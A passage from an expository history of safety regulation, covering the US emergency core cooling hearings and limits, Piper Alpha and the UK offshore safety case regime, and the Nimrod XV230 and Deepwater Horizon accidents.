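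By then the AEC had called a national hearing on the criteria, hoping to stop the dispute from delaying one plant after another. The hearing ran from January 1972 to July 1973. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor makers, a consortium of eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups with UCS as its technical arm. Daniel Ford, an economist, and Henry Kendall, a physicist, worked for UCS and so were parties to the dispute. They describe the hearing as the first in which the public could investigate the AEC's safety policy and how the agency had made its decisions. The transcript came to 20,000 pages.

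Cross-examination exposed disagreements that the AEC had kept internal. Two of its own specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned before the interim criteria came out that nobody could predict emergency cooling's performance well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing. Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge expert on cladding, named more than two dozen people in the AEC and its laboratories who shared his reservations. Outside the hearings, the AEC's advisers wrote in their *Report on Water Reactor Safety Research* (1972) that the computer programs and the cooling systems themselves needed more work.

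Supporters of the existing systems did not claim that anyone had tested one at full scale. Leeper (1973) argued in Physics Today that computer simulations, checked against many different experiments, gave enough assurance. His argument depends on whether the experiments covered the conditions that matter, and the Idaho tests had just revealed one that the simulations had missed.

Meanwhile, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others asked the AEC to close twenty reactors or reduce their power. The AEC refused, saying that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, not a guarantee, and that none of the experts the petitioners cited had called for such a step. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). The judges reasoned that if critical testimony were enough to close reactors, an agency could hardly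 consider stricter rules without endangering every existing licence. As with the Comet, anyone who wanted to stop a machine already in service faced a much heavier burden of proof.

### How the limits came about

The AEC published its final rule in January 1974. For every reactor, the owner had to calculate the effects of a range of pipe breaks, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with water pouring from both ends. The main limits are still in force in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*:

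- The cladding may not get hotter than 2,200°F.
- Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The reaction may not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.

The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must continue for as long as the decay heat requires.

The first two limits came largely from one set of experiments at Oak Ridge, which *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces through the hearing records. Hobson, a researcher there, heated pieces of cladding in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into rings and squashed the rings to find out when the metal would break instead of bending. Rings squashed at 275°F, roughly the boiling point of the water refilling a reactor, broke once brittle layers made up about 44% of the wall. The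 AEC's staff converted that thickness into 17% oxidation, a figure that companies could calculate more easily. Hobson also found that rings heated to 2,400°F were far more brittle than rings heated to 2,200°F, even when the same thickness of apparently sound metal remained. The staff therefore needed a temperature limit as well, and its *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) proposed 2,200°F in place of 2,300°F.

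Other researchers had heated cladding and dropped it into water to see if it survived, with more encouraging results. The commissioners found these tests reassuring but would not base the limits on them, because nobody knew all the forces that would act on the cladding in a real accident. Swollen tubes might push against each other, for example. The commissioners preferred metal that could still bend, since it would have the best chance of surviving forces nobody had predicted. A later French experiment supported their caution. One rod in a bundle broke into pieces at about 16% oxidation, although it had also reached about 2,430°F, well above the temperature limit.

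An appendix to the rule told owners how to do the calculation. British reactor operators made their own argument in a safety case, but American owners had to follow a deliberately pessimistic method. They had to assume that the reactor was running at 2% above its licensed power when the pipe broke, that decay heat was 20% above the standard value, and that the most damaging single failure had disabled part of the emergency cooling. Once a spot on the cladding had dried out during the blowdown, they could not assume that water would wet it again before the blowdown ended. Where the evidence was weak, owners had to assume something close to the worst. This protected the public against gaps in knowledge, but nobody could tell how large the actual safety margin was.

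### What LOFT found

LOFT ran its first large-break test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, seven years later than planned. The highest measured cladding temperature was about 960°F. In a second test at higher power, in May 1979, it was about 1,190°F. Water rewetted much of the core within seconds, during the blowdown, which the pessimistic rules did not let owners assume. Later large-break tests ran hotter but also stayed below 2,200°F.

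These results were much better evidence than those from the nine-inch core, because LOFT had real nuclear fuel and a complete emergency cooling system. But LOFT was still a model. It produced about a sixtieth of the heat of a large commercial reactor, and its core was less than half as long. The temperature sensors on the outside of the fuel rods may also have helped cool them. The tests make it likely that the margin in a large break was wide, but they don't establish its exact size for a commercial plant.

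Between the two tests, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water through a small valve that had stuck open. The emergency pumps started, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the flow. About half of the core melted, and about 45% of the cladding oxidised, according to the NRC. The NRC's rule on hydrogen had required owners to plan for up to 5%. The containment held in most of the radioactive material. The dispute had centred on whether water would reach the core after the largest pipe broke, and the risks of small leaks and of operators cutting the flow had received much less attention.

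In 1988 the NRC let reactor owners either keep the old pessimistic method or use a realistic model, provided they compared the model with experiments, estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability that the reactor would stay within the limits. In its guidance, the NRC accepted 95% as high enough. Suppose a realistic model predicts a peak of 1,600°F, with a 95% chance that the true figure is below 1,900°F. The reactor passes, and its owner may be able to raise its power, even if the old method would have given 2,150°F and left almost no room below the limit.

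This kind of proof is more informative because it includes an estimate of how wrong the answer might be. But removing pessimism from a calculation can weaken a limit that depended on it. Hache and Chung point out that the AEC used an old equation that overestimates oxidation to match the 17% limit to the experiments. With a more accurate equation, the limit should have been lower. If an owner calculates 17% with the more accurate equation, the cladding is closer to becoming brittle than the AEC intended.

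The limits also did not account for the effect of absorbed hydrogen, which nobody properly understood in 1973. Cladding that has absorbed a lot of hydrogen, as some does after long use or near a burst, can become brittle before it reaches 17% oxidation. The NRC (2014) proposed new criteria to deal with this, but the 17% limit was still in force in July 2026. The NRC has also received a more recent petition to drop the temperature and oxidation limits and instead cap the share of fuel rods that may burst.

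### Why the rules changed without an accident

The AEC's advisers had identified the problem by 1966, five years before the interim criteria. But they could only advise, and they agreed to keep their letter private. Insurers had pushed boiler owners to accept inspection, but they had less reason to push reactor owners because federal law capped liability for nuclear accidents.

The test results of 1970–71 had more effect because they leaked when opponents could use them. Citizens' groups had the right to contest a licence, licensing boards could refuse one, and utilities short of electricity needed to avoid long delays. UCS had the skill to ask awkward questions, but much of the most damaging testimony came from people inside the AEC and its laboratories. Without the hearing, they would not have been questioned in public. Some remained dissatisfied with the result, including Carl Hocevar,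 who wrote one of the computer programs that the AEC accepted for these calculations. He resigned in September 1974 to work for UCS, complaining that the AEC had ignored his laboratory's warnings about the limitations of such programs. A few weeks later Congress voted to split the AEC, so that the agency regulating reactors would no longer also promote them.

The industry replies that the rules were expensive, because they led to lost power, repeated analysis and delayed licences, and that the systems turned out to be adequate. The LOFT tests support the second claim for large breaks. But the makers had no such evidence when they called their designs adequately safe in 1968, and they had opposed much of the research that later supported those designs. The designs had also improved under outside pressure. General Electric added a system for flooding the core at Dresden only after the AEC's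 advisers objected to the original plans, and some of the reactors already running then had almost no emergency cooling.

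## Offshore oil: Piper Alpha and the safety case, 1988–1996

By 1988 British law required the owners of nuclear power stations and large chemical plants to set out in writing how they kept people safe. The owners of offshore oil platforms had no such duty, although a large platform was in effect a chemical plant where workers also lived and could not leave by road. After the explosions on Piper Alpha that July, regulators required a written account of this kind, called a safety case, for every new and existing platform and drilling rig in British waters.

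### Reactors, factories and chemical plants

The British safety case began with reactors. In 1957 a fire at the Windscale reactor spread radioactive material over north-west England, and two years later Parliament required a licence to run a commercial reactor. The law exempted the government's own Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale. The licensing inspectors of the 1960s worked without a detailed rulebook. The applicant wrote a report arguing that its design was safe, the inspectors questioned it, and the applicant needed their consent before important steps such as loading the fuel. This approach suited an industry whose power stations differed considerably.

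A second source was the 1972 report of Lord Robens's committee on safety at work. Britain had hundreds of detailed safety regulations, and the committee thought they encouraged employers to treat safety as the government's job. It wanted the people who created risks to be mainly responsible for controlling them. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 required employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a prosecution, the employer had to prove that doing more would not have been reasonably practicable.

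In June 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire and killed 28 workers. A temporary pipe had failed, and its installers had not calculated the bending forces on it. Two years later an accident at Seveso in Italy released dioxin, a poison. Barrell, the first head of the offshore division at HSE, the workplace safety regulator, writes in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that these accidents led to a European directive and then to British rules in 1984. The rules required operators of sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to send HSE a safety report containing certain information. Operators did not have to demonstrate that their precautions were adequate, and the report did not need HSE's acceptance.

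### Why offshore oil was different

The 1984 rules did not apply offshore, where safety law had grown out of the 1965 collapse of the drilling rig Sea Gem in the North Sea, which killed 13 men. A 1971 Act required every installation to have a manager with powers like those of a ship's master, and mostly prescriptive regulations followed on construction, emergencies and many other matters. Independent agencies approved by the Department of Energy did most of the certification, according to the US National Academies, and the department's inspectors visited platforms.

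The Department of Energy regulated offshore safety, but it also licensed oil companies and promoted production, much as America's Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated reactors. A committee under J. H. Burgoyne reviewed the arrangement in 1980. Its majority concluded that, on balance, safety should stay with the department, and the government agreed. Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, shows the two main parties still arguing about this ten years later. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said that Burgoyne had also recommended goal-setting rules and a single agency, and accused ministers of doing almost nothing about either recommendation before 1988.

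Dobson said that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations when Piper Alpha exploded. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. The two men may have been counting different people and different years. Wakeham also pointed out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster had found no evidence that the department put production before safety.

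### The safety measures on Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha had fire pumps, water sprays, emergency valves, lifeboats, evacuation drills and a written system for controlling maintenance. Most of the physical evidence sank, so what we know about how these measures performed on 6 July 1988 comes largely from witnesses. *Piper Alpha Case History* (Center for Chemical Process Safety, 2005) and *Piper Alpha – What have we learned?* (Macleod and Richardson, Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2018) both summarise Cullen's findings.

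The permit-to-work system should have stopped anyone from using equipment under repair. Two pumps injected condensate, a liquid made mostly of propane, into the oil pipeline. The day shift had shut down pump A for maintenance and, under a separate permit, removed its safety valve, which was on the floor above, and covered the opening with a plate. Neither permit referred to the other, the safety office filed suspended permits by trade instead of by location, and nobody mentioned the valve when the shifts changed. At about 9.45 pm pump B stopped, and the night shift apparently started pump A. Condensate leaked from the plate and exploded at about 10 pm, after as little as 30 kilograms had escaped.

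The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had set them to manual so that divers would not be sucked into the intakes. Grilles covered the intakes, and other platforms switched off the automatic start only when divers were working close to the intakes. On Piper Alpha the pumps stayed on manual most of the time, although a 1983 audit had recommended ending the practice. Men tried to reach the pumps after the explosion, but smoke and fire stopped them.

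Even with the pumps running, the deluge system would have delivered much less water than its designers intended. The company had known since 1984 that scale was blocking the nozzles. In a test two months before the disaster, about half the nozzles in the worst-affected part of the platform were blocked. Work to replace the pipes was behind schedule. Water might have cooled the gas pipes enough to delay their failure, though it could not have put out the oil fire.

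Piper Alpha's safety also depended on isolating it from connected platforms in an emergency. An emergency valve on its oil export line seems not to have closed tightly, and two of those platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept pumping oil for up to an hour because their managers were waiting for instructions. Their oil flowed back to Piper Alpha and burned beneath the gas pipes. The first gas pipe burst at about 10.20 pm, and after that nobody could have saved the platform. Its steel had no fireproofing, and management knew that a large fire fed by a high-pressure line could destroy the structure within 10 or 15 minutes.

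Most of the crew went to the accommodation block, as trained, and waited for orders to leave, which never came. The evacuation plan relied on helicopters, but black smoke covered the landing deck within about a minute of the first explosion. The crew launched no lifeboats. At least 81 men died in the accommodation block. Most of the 61 survivors ignored the plan and reached the sea by climbing down ropes or jumping, some from more than 50 metres up. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers.

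### What the managers and inspectors had believed

Senior managers at Occidental, the operator, thought the permit system worked because nobody had told them otherwise, though they had some warning. A rigger had died on the platform in September 1987, partly because of failures in permits and shift handovers, and the company had pleaded guilty to an offence. A senior maintenance technician had also raised concerns at a head office meeting earlier in 1988. Cullen found that the crew had "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the permit procedure.

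About a year before the disaster, an engineering report warned Occidental that a large gas fire could make it hard to evacuate the platform. Management thought such a fire unlikely and dismissed the warning, citing protective systems that already had faults on record. Drills might have revealed the other faults, but the crew had held only 13 evacuation drills in one six-month period, when the rules called for one a week, and no full shutdown drill in three years.

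The government's inspectors had visited in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the disaster. They examined a sample of the equipment and missed faults that Cullen called clear-cut and easy to find. Vielvoye reported that Cullen judged the visits "superficial to the point of being little use" as a test of safety. Cullen blamed understaffing and poor guidance, but he also doubted that inspections of this kind could ever show how well a company managed safety. For example, an inspector who sees a correctly completed permit form learns little about how the night shift uses it.

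A lack of complaints from workers was also poor evidence of safety. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1991), MPs said that contract workers who raised safety problems feared a note on their file reading "not required back", and Wakeham asked for proof. A year later Parliament made it unlawful to dismiss an offshore safety representative for carrying out that role.

### Cullen's proposals

Cullen published his report in November 1990, and the government accepted all 106 recommendations the same day. He wanted HSE to take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which it did in April 1991. He also wanted the owner of each installation to submit a safety case, supported by analyses of the risk of fire, whether the emergency systems could survive an accident, whether smoke and gas could enter the accommodation, and how people would escape (Mansfield, 1992). Each analysis corresponds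 to something that went wrong on Piper Alpha.

Wakeham defended the move to goal-setting rules partly by arguing that safety objectives often conflict offshore. Automatic fire pumps, for example, protect the crew from fire but endanger a diver near the intake. A rule that requires automatic pumps leaves divers in danger, while one that allows manual operation during diving can leave a platform unprotected for months. Under a goal-setting rule, the owner has to consider both dangers and justify the compromise to someone else.

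HSE needed enough qualified people to judge these justifications. Barrell reported that its offshore division had grown from about 100 staff to 226 by April 1992, with a target of 400, and that its budget was due to rise from £13 million to £35 million a year.

### The 1992 Regulations

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1992) came into force in May 1993. They applied to fixed platforms and mobile drilling rigs, and the process worked roughly as follows:

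1. The owner identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, estimated the risk, and showed that its measures had reduced the risk, or would reduce it, to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).
2. The owner showed that its management system was adequate to meet the law and that people independent of line management would audit it.
3. The owner sent HSE the case. For a new fixed platform, it also had to send an earlier case for the design, while changes were still affordable.
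4. HSE's specialists examined the case and raised objections, which the owner had to answer. HSE then decided whether to accept it.
5. The owner had to run the installation as the case described, and revise the case when circumstances changed.

Operators of existing installations had until November 1993 to submit a safety case, and from the end of November 1995 they could not legally run an installation without an accepted one. Drugs already on sale in 1962 had no such firm deadline.

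Some companies objected to formal acceptance because onshore plants did not need it. Barrell replied that it made no sense to require a demonstration of safety if nobody decided whether it had succeeded. He also thought offshore workers needed the extra assurance because they were isolated and an accident could spread very quickly.

Each installation had to have a temporary refuge where people could shelter while somebody assessed the emergency and organised an evacuation. The Regulations also required protected routes to the refuge and from there to the lifeboats. HSE's guidance limited the chance of an accident making the refuge unusable before the end of its stated time to 1 in 1,000 a year. On Piper Alpha, the stated time might have been about an hour, roughly as long as men waited in the accommodation block.

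Nobody could check this limit by experience. Showing with 95% confidence that refuges fail less than once in 1,000 years takes 3,000 refuge-years without a failure, by the 3/n rule. The 216 British installations that submitted cases in 1993 would together have needed about 14 years. The owner instead had to calculate the figure using quantified risk assessment. An analyst lists the possible leaks, fires, collisions and structural failures, estimates how often each will happen, and works out how likely each is to fill the refuge with smoke or cut it off from the lifeboats. The analyst then adds up the results to get the yearly chance that the refuge will fail.

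Like an aircraft's fault tree, this calculation can be wrong if it overlooks a possible accident or a cause shared by several failures. Companies told HSE that it relied too heavily on these calculations. Barrell agreed that nobody should use them mechanically or in place of engineering judgment, and said they were most useful for ranking risks and comparing options.

### An ALARP calculation

The owner had to meet the limit for the refuge and also make any further improvement that was reasonably practicable. The legal meaning of that phrase comes from a 1949 case about a miner killed by a rock fall. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk.

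Suppose that a platform will run for another 20 years. A serious gas fire is expected once every 500 years and would kill 30 people on average, mostly because smoke would enter the refuge. Better smoke dampers would cut the average to 6 deaths. They cost £3 million to install and £50,000 a year to maintain. The owner values preventing one death at £1 million. The figures are invented, and the example ignores inflation and interest.

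- Expected deaths now: 30 ÷ 500 = 0.06 a year
- Expected deaths with the dampers: 6 ÷ 500 = 0.012 a year
- Deaths prevented: 0.06 − 0.012 = 0.048 a year, or 0.96 over 20 years
- Value of the benefit: 0.96 × £1 million = £960,000
- Cost: £3 million + (20 × £50,000) = £4 million
- Cost divided by benefit: £4 million ÷ £960,000 = about 4.2

An owner who simply compared costs and benefits would reject the dampers. Under ALARP the owner may still have to fit them, because the owner can refuse only if the cost is grossly greater than the benefit. The law sets no ratio for this. If HSE sets the ratio at six to one, the owner must pay for the dampers.

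If the fire were instead likely only once in 1,000 years, the dampers would prevent 0.48 deaths, the ratio would rise to 8.3, and the owner could refuse them. The owner could also refuse if the fire were likely once in 500 years but the platform were due to close in 10 years, because the ratio would then be about 7.3. The owner of a platform near the end of its life may therefore not have to make an improvement that is required on a newer one, even if both crews face the same yearly risk.

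No platform has operated for 500 years, so analysts estimate the frequency of the fire from records of smaller leaks, models of how gas ignites and a good deal of judgment. The owner commissions the estimate and saves £4 million if it is low, so HSE has to examine the assumptions as well as the arithmetic.

### Performance standards and independent verification

An accepted case could still rest on equipment that did not work. New rules on fire, explosion and emergency response dealt with part of this problem in 1995. According to Melville (1995), they largely overlapped with the 1992 Regulations but went further in one respect, by requiring the owner to identify the systems its safety strategy depended on and write a performance standard for each. Owners now apply such standards to fire pumps, for example. HSE told its inspectors to check whether competent and independent people were examining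 the equipment.

In 1996 HSE extended independent checking to all safety-critical parts of an installation. These were the parts whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, and the parts meant to prevent an accident or limit its effects. An independent and competent person had to comment on the owner's list of these parts and on the plan for examining them, and the examinations had to continue throughout the installation's life. According to HSE's *A guide to the integrity, workplace environment and miscellaneous aspects*, the new rules also ended the 1974 certification system.

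Under the old system, a surveyor from a government-approved agency issued a certificate that the platform was fit for use. The new verifier checked whether particular equipment met the standards on which the safety case relied. On Piper Alpha, a verifier working to a standard for the deluge system would have had to report that half the nozzles in one module were blocked. But the owner chose and paid the verifier, who no longer needed government approval. The verifier could even work for the owner, if independent of the managers responsible for the equipment. Unlike Hartford with its boiler inspectors, a verifier's employer did not have to pay for the damage if the inspection missed something.

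### HSE's evaluation

HSE evaluated the Regulations before the deadline for existing installations passed, because the commission that supervised it did not want to wait until 1997 or 1998 for results. HSE's report, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), combines five studies. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed 78 managers, collected costs from companies and surveyed 1,102 workers at heliports and on flights. HSE staff examined the records of its assessments and the risk calculations in thirteen safety cases.

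The Aberdeen researchers estimated that the Regulations had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. The 19 companies that supplied figures reported £971 million of safety spending linked to Cullen's report and the Regulations between 1992 and 1995. About 80% of it paid for physical changes, including £202 million for refuges and £121 million for moving or separating living quarters. About 14% paid for preparing safety cases, although critics inside the industry complained of excessive paperwork.

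By March 1995 HSE had raised 588 serious objections to safety cases. Owners had to resolve 13 of these objections before HSE could accept their cases. In a sample of cases, about 10% of the objections led to real changes in equipment or management, and the rest led to clearer explanations or more information. The owner of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines. The owner of another installation promised to protect the route from the refuge to the lifeboats against heat. One owner withdrew its case and stopped offering its rig in Britain after HSE objected that it had not shown the risks to be tolerable. HSE thought that many owners had probably improved their cases before submitting them because they expected scrutiny, but it could not measure this.

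HSE had made no final rejections. It had accepted 89 of the 216 cases for existing installations, fewer than it had planned to accept by then, and had eight months left to decide on the rest. A refusal after the deadline would have shut down a working platform, so HSE had a strong reason to negotiate.

In the thirteen cases with enough figures to compare risks before and after improvements, expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. The data for individual installations imply that expected deaths on the other ten fell by roughly half. One small platform, where people worked only occasionally, had the highest individual risk, and that risk did not change.

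The companies and their contractors had calculated this reduction, not observed it, and the calculation partly covered work they had not finished. HSE argued that many errors would cancel out in a comparison of before and after. An error that affects both figures equally, such as an inflated estimate of how often gas leaks, does cancel out, but too much optimism about how well a new fire wall will work does not, because that affects only the "after" figure.

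The starting figure also looks high. The thirteen installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce, so if the rest had faced similar risks, the industry would have lost about 50 people a year. Woolfson counts 400 deaths in 25 years, or 16 a year, even with Piper Alpha included (*Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*). Either the thirteen installations were far more dangerous than the rest or the calculations overstated the risk.

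HSE also could not tell how much of the improvement was due to the Regulations. Nine of the 21 companies surveyed said the Regulations had directly influenced their safety management, while most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. Some of the work on the old platforms had commercial motives. A prescriptive rule of 1989, which took effect years before any safety case, made companies fit emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, and the 19 companies spent £465 million on these valves by 1992. The rule dealt directly with the burning pipelines that destroyed Piper Alpha.

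Most workers (72%) said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But more than a fifth thought that HSE wrote the cases, and nearly a quarter thought that the cases were HSE's instructions to companies. The workers' confidence shows that the system had a good reputation, which is weak evidence that it worked.

### Arguing for safety

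The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers who tested separately written computer programs in 1986. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she objects that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also lists this confirmation bias among the main problems with safety cases in practice. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. An engineer looking for support for the claim "the crew can evacuate by helicopter" might count the helicopters and time the flights. One trying to refute it would probably ask what happens if smoke covers the landing deck.

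Leveson also fears that a regulator who reads a long argument for safety will start to think like the people who wrote it. An inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft later described a safety case with this kind of fault. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, a 2018 study of safety engineers, raises a related objection, that safety cases depend heavily on the regulator's culture. A small or timid agency may accept a safety case that a stronger one would send back.

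Defenders reply that other systems are also prone to confirmation bias. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an email discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs for the FAA don't suffer badly from the bias if it is so serious. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another exchange on the same mailing list, a defender said that some companies submit the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors treat it the same way. This is a fair answer to the claim that safety cases are uniquely biased, but it doesn't show that either group of assessors is free of bias. One engineer's impression of colleagues is also weak evidence about a bias that people rarely notice in themselves.

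Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who work on safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They reject other criticisms, such as the claim that companies always write the case after finishing the design. The offshore record partly supports the critics on this point, because HSE complained that some of the first thirteen design cases arrived too late to have much influence. HSE thought this was partly because the rules were new, but owners also faced a lasting difficulty, since they could not write a case in detail until the design was detailed enough.

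Other critics doubted that companies were keeping the promises in their safety cases. Whyte, Tombs and Smith (1995), in *Offshore Safety Management in the "New Era"*, studied workers' experiences during an industry campaign to cut costs. In HSE's own survey, workers who described changes that made them feel less safe often mentioned smaller crews and heavier workloads. Woolfson reported that 11 important safety valves had malfunctioned during a shutdown of Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha, though he attributed the number only to "some sources".

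The lack of good outcome data is a harder objection to answer. Leveson complained that people who write about safety cases mostly explain how to prepare one and seldom test whether it helps. Habli and colleagues replied that the same complaint applies to every safety activity, which is true but doesn't settle whether safety cases help. Britain introduced the Regulations everywhere at once, so there were no similar platforms without safety cases for comparison.

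Britain has had no offshore fire or explosion on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, and Piper Alpha was the only one in the roughly 20 years of production up to then. If that was the true rate and the Regulations had no effect, there would be about a one in five chance of having no others from 1993 to 2026. Smaller gas leaks are frequent enough to reveal a change sooner, and Cullen recommended a national database of them. A fall in leaks would be good evidence that companies were preventing more accidents, but not that the refuge would keep out smoke when prevention failed.

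## Accidents under rules that demanded proof, 2006–2024

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft developed from the Comet, and this one, XV230, had entered service in 1969. The fire started when fuel escaped onto a very hot pipe, and enemy action played no part. The Nimrod fleet's safety case, completed the year before, had listed the danger of fire from that pipe and rated it tolerable.

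Organisations required to demonstrate safety can go back to merely asserting it, with more paperwork. This happened in different ways with the Nimrod, an American drilling rig, a Boeing airliner and a London tower block.

### The Nimrod was "safe anyway"

From September 2002, British rules required a safety case for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the safety case for the Nimrod, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the fleet wrote the rest. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry report quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

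The pipe carried engine air at about 400 degrees through a bay beside a fuel tank. The makers had fitted it in about 1969 and extended the system in about 1979. Nimrods began refuelling in the air in 1982, during the Falklands War, and the makers fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. During refuelling, fuel could overflow and reach the bay. The bay had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not get to it in flight. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct of the same kind burst on another Nimrod.

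*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, describes how three organisations handled the paperwork on this hazard. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire risk from the pipe was among them. At meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that the job was done and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fire risk tolerable on inadequate grounds. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

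The review traced much of this to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Anyone who believed that would see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. But Nimrods did not refuel in the air for roughly their first 13 years, so those years provided no evidence about the most likely source of the fuel. The RAF had also begun to use its ageing Nimrods much more heavily in the late 1990s.

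The people who flew and repaired the aircraft might have noticed the problem. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that none of these people had helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed. He listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases, including great length, routine outsourcing to consultants, and audits that checked the process but not the argument. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, so the ministry could have known about these faults before it accepted the Nimrod safety case.

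Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed services to write short ones themselves, with help from maintenance and flight crews, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. The new name partly answers Leveson's criticism that people who argue for safety look for evidence of it, but it is easy to adopt without changing anything else. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent authority for military airworthiness, which Haddon-Cave welcomed. The authority probably matters more than the name, because the ministry had been judging arguments about its own aircraft. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

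### The last barrier at Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up a well in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. A blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed, should have closed the well. Its last resort was a blind shear ram, a pair of steel blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. The blades closed on the pipe but did not seal the well.

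American rules were mostly prescriptive and did not require a safety case. *Regulatory Reform* (2012), by the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, notes that no regulator had to review critical test results from the well before work continued. The agency in charge, the Minerals Management Service, had about one inspector for every 54 offshore facilities in the Gulf. The presidential commission on the spill pointed out that the agency also collected the government's oil revenue, which gave it a reason to favour drilling (Safety+Health, *Blame to go around*).

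The agency had good reason to doubt the blades. National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Blowout Preventer System* (2012) describes a study the agency had commissioned from West Engineering in 2002. In workshop tests, five of seven preventers cut the pipe. After the engineers allowed for the pressure of water and drilling fluid at depth, only three of six passed. With so few tests, the true success rate could plausibly have been between 12% and 88%, and even 88% would be poor for a last line of defence.

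Another study, by the risk management company Det Norske Veritas, put the preventer's reliability at 99%. The company calculated this from the hours that preventers were out of service, as a share of the hours they were installed. This measures availability, and a preventer could be available 99% of the time and still fail in half of all blowouts. Det Norske Veritas also predicted that a preventer with two blind shear rams would seal a well only about 70% of the time. Deepwater Horizon's preventer had one blind shear ram.

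Most shear rams also could not cut the thick joints between lengths of drill pipe, which make up 5% to 8% of the pipe's length. If the crew had no time to position the pipe, a single ram would meet a joint, and probably fail, in at least one emergency in 20.

Engineers also tested the blades under easier conditions than a blowout, at the surface, with the pipe hanging straight and free to fall away once cut. In the well, the pipe lay against one side of the preventer, partly outside the reach of the blades. The academies' committee thought the weight of the pipe pressing down also made cutting and sealing harder. It recommended that rules require impartial testing under the most demanding conditions of an emergency.

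Since 2003 the agency had required drilling companies to show that their shear rams could cut the pipe they planned to use. But the official who approved BP's permit for the well told investigators in May 2010 that he had not looked for this evidence and did not recall being told to. A company could therefore get a permit approved without submitting the required evidence.

The presidential commission favoured moving towards the British system. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* objected that safety cases leave too much to the oil companies. The government instead made companies adopt formal safety management systems from 2011, and in 2016 it issued detailed rules on blowout preventers and well control.

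Those rules have changed with each administration. In 2019 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement revised 68 of the 342 provisions and added 33. The bureau said in its announcement that none of the revisions contradicted the recommendations of the disaster's many investigations. By then it had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*. In 2023 the Interior Department, which oversees the bureau, issued a new version, saying the 2019 one had weakened some safety provisions. Preventers must now always be able to close and seal the well against the highest pressure expected at the surface.

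How much that requirement means depends on who checks it. Companies use independent engineers for some of the checks, and the 2023 rule requires companies to send the engineers' qualifications to the bureau. In February 2026 the bureau proposed letting companies keep these on file and provide them only on request, according to Federal Register (2026). The proposal would also give companies 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a preventer failure. The bureau expects no harm to safety because it could still ask for the documents, but an agency short of staff may not do so. The bureau estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry about $434,000 over ten years, which is very little for an industry of this size.

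### A rating based on pilots' reactions

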